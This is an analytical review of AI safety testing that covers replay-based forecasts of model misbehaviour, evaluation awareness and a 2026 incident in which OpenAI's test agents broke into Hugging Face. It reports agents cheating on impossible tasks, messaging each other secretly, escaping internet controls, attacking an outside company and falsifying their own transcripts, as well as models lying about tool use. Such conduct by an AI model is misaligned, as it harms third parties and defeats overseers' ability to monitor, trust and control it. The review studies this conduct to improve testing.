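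*White-box* evidence comes from the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. Researchers could look for an internal pattern that is present when a model handles known tests and absent when it does real work, and then check for it in runs where the model wrote nothing about testing. They could also suppress the pattern and rerun the scenario. If a model that had behaved well then misbehaved, its good conduct probably depended on recognising the test. Because any damage to a model might change its behaviour, they would need to suppress unrelated patterns to the same degree for comparison. They would also need to check that the pattern didn't represent something broader, such as fiction. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think that people don't yet understand the insides of models well enough to base a rigorous safety assessment on them. This kind of experiment requires less understanding,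 since it only has to show whether one suspected cause affects one result.

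## Test results compared with deployment and real incidents

An experiment inside an invented scenario can show why a model misbehaved there, but not how often it will misbehave with real users. Finding that out requires comparing a written forecast with what the model does after release. OpenAI published a study of this kind in June 2026. In July, some of its agents broke into another company's systems during a test, so outsiders can now also compare OpenAI's tests with a real incident.

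### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method in five steps.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with a model already in use. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed before.
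4. Write fixed instructions for an AI grader for each kind of misbehaviour, and count the share of replies it flags. That share is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same grader on the new model's real replies and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing details that could identify users. The conversations came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before answering. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or unsafe answers about self-harm, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

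Measuring failures in a random sample of real conversations comes close to measuring what Yu and colleagues call exposure. The sample already contains each kind of request in its natural proportion, so failure rates don't need to be weighted by prevalence.

### Whether the forecasts had the right direction

A developer first wants to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI already had a test for this, a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. The test covers nine of the 20 categories, giving 27 comparisons across three model changes.

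| | Replay had the right direction | Hard prompts had the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Rate changed less than that | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All comparisons | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

Replay did much better than the other method when the rate changed substantially. When the rate hardly changed, neither method did much better than chance, but mistakes matter less in those cases.

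Three of the hard prompts' six misses in the first row concern extremism. Every model had a failure rate of zero on those prompts, so the prompts predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without the extremism comparisons, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. The zeros are a weakness, because a test that no model fails can't predict a change, but they make the gap between the two methods look wider than it is on the other comparisons.

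GPT-5.1 helped with violent wrongdoing on 4.1% of the hard prompts, up from 1.8% for GPT-5. In real use, the rate of such replies fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. The hard prompts may accurately show how a model handles those unusual requests, but they were a poor proxy for how it handled the requests people usually make.

### Whether they had the right rate

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also forecast the rate of each behaviour. The median error was 1.5-fold, so a behaviour that occurred 10 times per 100,000 replies would typically have a forecast of about 15 or 7. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

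| Behaviour | Previous model's real rate | Forecast | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's best result is in the first row, where lying about tools became three times as common and the forecast was within 5% of the real rate. Its worst, in the last row, is for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. That forecast was 21 times too low, whereas assuming no change would have been off by a factor of about three.

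Replay scored better than a forecast of no change from the last release in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66), so there is no evidence that it improved on that forecast overall. Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold and in only 3 of the other 9. But selecting the categories with large changes favours replay, because a forecast of no change is wrong by at least 1.5-fold in all of them. A developer also can't select them before the release, because it doesn't yet know which rates will change.

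The reported correlation between forecast and real rates is 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs. A high correlation is easy to get here because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so almost any sensible forecast will put them in roughly the right order. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for forecasts from replay and 0.87 for forecasts that reuse the last release's rates.

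The team registered predictions before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the method and registered new ones after the release but before looking at the results. They later found and corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing the forecasts with.

| Forecasts | *p* against last release's rates | *p* against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release, 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
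| Registered after release, results unseen, 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the errors | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts the team filed before release showed no significant advantage over either alternative. The corrected analysis favours replay over the hard prompts, but the team made the corrections after seeing the results and says the comparison isn't confirmatory. The team deserves credit for publishing all three versions, since the corrections made its own method look worse.

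Many of the largest errors seem fixable. To find their source, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself, so any difference from its real rates had to come from the replay software, not from changes in what users asked. The software accounted for most of the worst errors. The researchers estimate that with perfect software, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main fault was a difference between the replay software and the system that serves real users, which they say they have since fixed. Confirming that the fix worked would require new forecasts.

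### What the comparison validates

The study is unusually good evidence of predictive validity, but it only predicts what OpenAI's grader will flag after release. If the grader misses half of all harmful replies, it will miss about half in both the replay and real use, and the forecast will still look accurate. The researchers used graders that OpenAI had already checked for its system cards, but they acknowledge that detecting deception often depends on whether the model's intentions appear in its reasoning.

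A flagged reply also isn't harm. Nobody followed the users to find out whether they acted on the answer.

The main study's sample also leaves out business accounts, programmers who reach the model through their own software, chats with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data. The study replays only one reply at a time, so a fraud carried out over weeks might appear in the sample as a single friendly, harmless message.

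Replay's most serious gap is rare harms. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it (1 − e^(−0.1)). A service that handled 100 million conversations a day would have ten such failures a day on average. The researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this in the calculation, but this requires knowing which conversations are risky. OpenAI therefore presents replay as a supplement to adversarial tests.

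Replay can find new kinds of misbehaviour if they are common enough. The researchers looked back at GPT-5.1 and found that their automated search would have revealed calculator hacking before release. They describe this as limited evidence because it is only one example and the behaviour was fairly common.

### Whether a model can tell replay from a test

Replayed conversations should be hard to recognise as tests, since real people wrote the user's side. The researchers checked this with GPT-5.2. They gave a separate copy of the model a finished transcript and asked whether it came from a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for *metagaming*, any reasoning about how people oversee or score the model.

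| Source of the transcripts | Copy judged it a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

Replay is far closer to real use than to the tests on every measure, which is probably the study's clearest advantage over conventional test suites. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own old conversations. A new model would see an older model's replies in its history, which might give it a clue that it is being tested, and the GPT-5.2 check doesn't cover that possibility.

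The near-100% figures don't necessarily mean a test is invalid. The copy also recognised 99.9% of transcripts from AIME, the mathematics exam, but knowing that a question comes from an exam doesn't help a model solve it. Recognition is a greater problem for tests of conduct, though how much it occurs varies a lot among them. Nearly all the mentions of an alignment test in the scheming group came from a single set of tasks about sabotaging a safety evaluation.

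Agents are harder to replay because they may use tools hundreds of times, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, the researchers had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from the time, and records of earlier tool responses. A judge then tried to identify the real session in each pair. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these materials and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The result would be more convincing with a different judge, because GPT-5.4 both simulated the tools and judged the sessions.

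### A version for people outside the company

Outside evaluators can't see OpenAI's conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that people agreed to share in return for free use of older ChatGPT models. The researchers replayed about 100,000 of these with newer models and compared the results with OpenAI's private data.

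In the main study, forecasts were less accurate with WildChat than with recent private data, with average errors of 2.44-fold and 1.75-fold. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, significantly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. That is probably still not accurate enough for a regulator to rely on alone.

For the six categories of behaviour that matter most in agents, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. This isn't surprising, because two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

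Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a grader can't easily tell that a model is hiding its doubts without seeing the reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four developers by how often GPT-5.4 found something wrong with a reply. Eleven of these models had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings were almost identical (ρ = 0.97). This could mean that everyday conversations reveal a model's readiness to do something terrible, or that Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults, such as making things up, which would make Petri the proxy. Sheahan and Carroll say they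 don't know which is right. The second explanation seems more likely to me, given how undemanding most WildChat conversations are.

The judge is an OpenAI model, so it may also favour OpenAI's own products, as the researchers acknowledge. The ranking hardly changed when they repeated it with a second OpenAI model as the judge, but this doesn't rule out a bias that both models share.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

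The 2026 incidents involved agents that used tools and worked for days in situations that a replay of ordinary chats would not contain. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents attack software to retrieve a hidden string. Between the 11th and the 13th, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never meant to release. The released model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

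In general terms, the pathway had six links:

1. Some agents received tasks that were probably impossible, and a very large allowance of time to think.
2. They looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up.
3. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave messages for one another.
4. They got past the controls that kept them off the internet.
5. They broke into an outside company's systems.
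6. OpenAI's staff didn't recognise what was happening in time to stop it.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR, and the third, from Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, which they relied heavily on AI agents to read. They warn that these agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say any removals important to their conclusions are noted in the text.

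The two accounts differ on motive. OpenAI describes agents trying to look up solutions as a primary driver, while Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained them properly. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores. A test item that only records whether a model copies answers would therefore miss a model that already has the answer and attacks a company to make that answer look legitimate.

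### Which links had a test

The usual comparison with pre-release tests only partly applies here, because a model that nobody plans to release wouldn't normally get a system card. But the June replay study lists several tests that OpenAI's researchers had run on GPT-5.2, which shows what kinds of test already existed.

| Link | Existing test or check | How it relates to the link |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | OpenAI's own record of scores | No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks |
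| Cheating instead of stopping | Tests for cheating, including impossible coding tasks | Close to the start of the link, but a coding shortcut is much less serious than an attack on a company |
| Agents cooperating without permission | A test of collusion between subagents | Related, though the July agents had separate tasks and weren't supposed to meet |
| Escaping isolation | Security checks of the test environment | Tested the barrier, but not against many agents sharing what they found |
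| Breaking into systems | ExploitGym | Reproduces the skill, but not the decision to use it on an outsider |
| Staff response | None that a model could take | Depends on the company |

The list shows that such tests existed, but not whether OpenAI had run them on the internal model. Even so, the table suggests that the main gap was in testing the links together. OpenAI had ways to test for hacking skill and for a tendency to cheat, but the danger came from a model that had both, with hundreds of copies able to share their discoveries.

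Most tests treat each run as independent, and this incident shows why that can be a mistake. Suppose each of 20,000 isolated agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way onto the internet. About two will find one, and the measured failure rate would be 0.01%. If those two can tell the others how, hundreds may get out, even though no agent has become better at escaping on its own.

A routine audit of the test items might also have reduced the risk. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Some may have been solvable but very hard, but the test's creators had already warned that a fraction might be impossible. Anthropic advises treating repeated failure as a sign of a broken task. The usual purpose is to get accurate scores, but in this case broken tasks seem to have helped cause the harm.

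Other features of the test also contributed. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, which evaluators have good reason to do, and had let the models reason for far longer than its products allow. The testing itself therefore added to the risk. Tests that a company runs just before release can't prevent harm that happens while the company is still testing.

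Reading logs is still useful, but in the incident agents tried to alter the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they assessed. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. It would therefore help auditors to check whether they have been given logs of that kind or records that agents could have altered.

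### Anthropic's breaches

Anthropic's three breaches also happened during hacking tests, and the company found them only when it reviewed its transcripts. A test of hacking skill reproduces the break-in, but a different test item is needed to check whether a model notices that a target is real and leaves it alone.

AISI's simulated hacking exercises, which prohibited attacks on an outsider's software, come much closer to this missing link than a hacking score does.

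### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI built a new evaluation to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks systems outside the task. In preliminary experiments, such attacks could be more than 100 times rarer when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software of OpenAI's coding product. This is reassuring about customers' use of the model, but it also means that a test suite run only with that setup would have been very misleading about how the same model behaves in OpenAI's own research.

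The company also plans to test alignment throughout a model's development, including in models it uses only internally. This addresses the most obvious gap, since the internal model could do harm without being released. The company also plans more tests of whether models take unauthorised actions or exceed the limits of a task, and audits that look for problems nobody has listed.

Some of the planned training targets the same behaviour. OpenAI is building exercises that reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and others that teach them to distrust instructions from unknown agents. This may well make the models safer. But if the exercises resemble the new tests, Goodhart's law will apply, and the test scores will become a less reliable measure of safety. OpenAI also notes that future incidents may differ from this one.

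### Incident counts are proxies too

Incident counts are a poor way to settle arguments about test scores. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overstepping and deception. One case is enough to prove that something can happen, but the total doesn't give a rate. METR adds cases as it finds them, so the total depends on what companies disclose and where METR looks.

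*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses self-driving cars to explain the problem. Companies testing them in California had to report how often the automated system disengaged. People used the figures to compare companies, although the state hadn't designed them for that. A company that tested on quiet roads could report fewer disengagements than one with a better car on busy streets. National crash reports have a similar weakness, because they don't record how far the cars drove, and several reports may describe the same crash.

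Lin and colleagues argue that a fair comparison needs an outcome that reflects the attribute being measured, a measure of exposure, similar conditions, and a known process for detecting and reporting events. Their position paper contains no new data, and they don't claim that the argument applies unchanged to every kind of AI, but it applies quite naturally to agents. If company A reports 10 incidents in a million agent sessions and company B reports 4 in 100,000, B has fewer incidents but four times A's reported rate. By Lin and colleagues' criteria, even comparing those rates is fair only if the incidents reflect the attribute being measured, the conditions were similar, and it is known how each company detects and reports incidents.

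| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported | 10 | 4 |
| Reported rate per million sessions | 10 | 40 |
| Share of incidents the company detects | 80% | 20% |
| True rate per million sessions | 12.5 | 200 |

Company B has fewer reported incidents, but its true rate is 16 times as high. A company that improved its monitoring would also seem to become more dangerous, because it would detect more incidents. The unit to count isn't obvious either, since the Hugging Face intrusion could be one incident, or about 700 if each participating agent counts.

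Better data would require cooperation from the companies, but Lin and colleagues point out that whoever operates a system usually has both the best records of exposure and an interest in the result. In their example, a study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars could calculate crash rates only because Waymo supplied the mileage. The same applies to OpenAI's replay study. Lin and colleagues recommend openness about methods and independent replication rather than excluding the operator. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR similarly wants companies to track incidents systematically and outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

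### Hindsight

After an incident, the test that would have caught it looks obvious. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same kind of test, and on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it.

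METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had already assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The general danger was therefore foreseeable, but that doesn't mean the route was. One of the investigators, writing for Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "absolutely wild" and described what was surprising about it. A list of six links drawn up afterwards leaves out the other routes that seemed just as plausible in June but did not lead to an incident.

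OpenAI says the system it now uses to read models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the company used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so catching that attack now is only weak evidence that they would catch a different one.

It is fairer to judge a missed warning by how often similar warnings turn out to be false alarms. If staff see 400 such alerts a year and one precedes a serious breach, ignoring any particular alert is an understandable mistake. But ignoring them may still be the wrong policy, because pausing a test for an hour does far less harm than a break-in at another company. Under OpenAI's new rule, which reflects this difference, staff should pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
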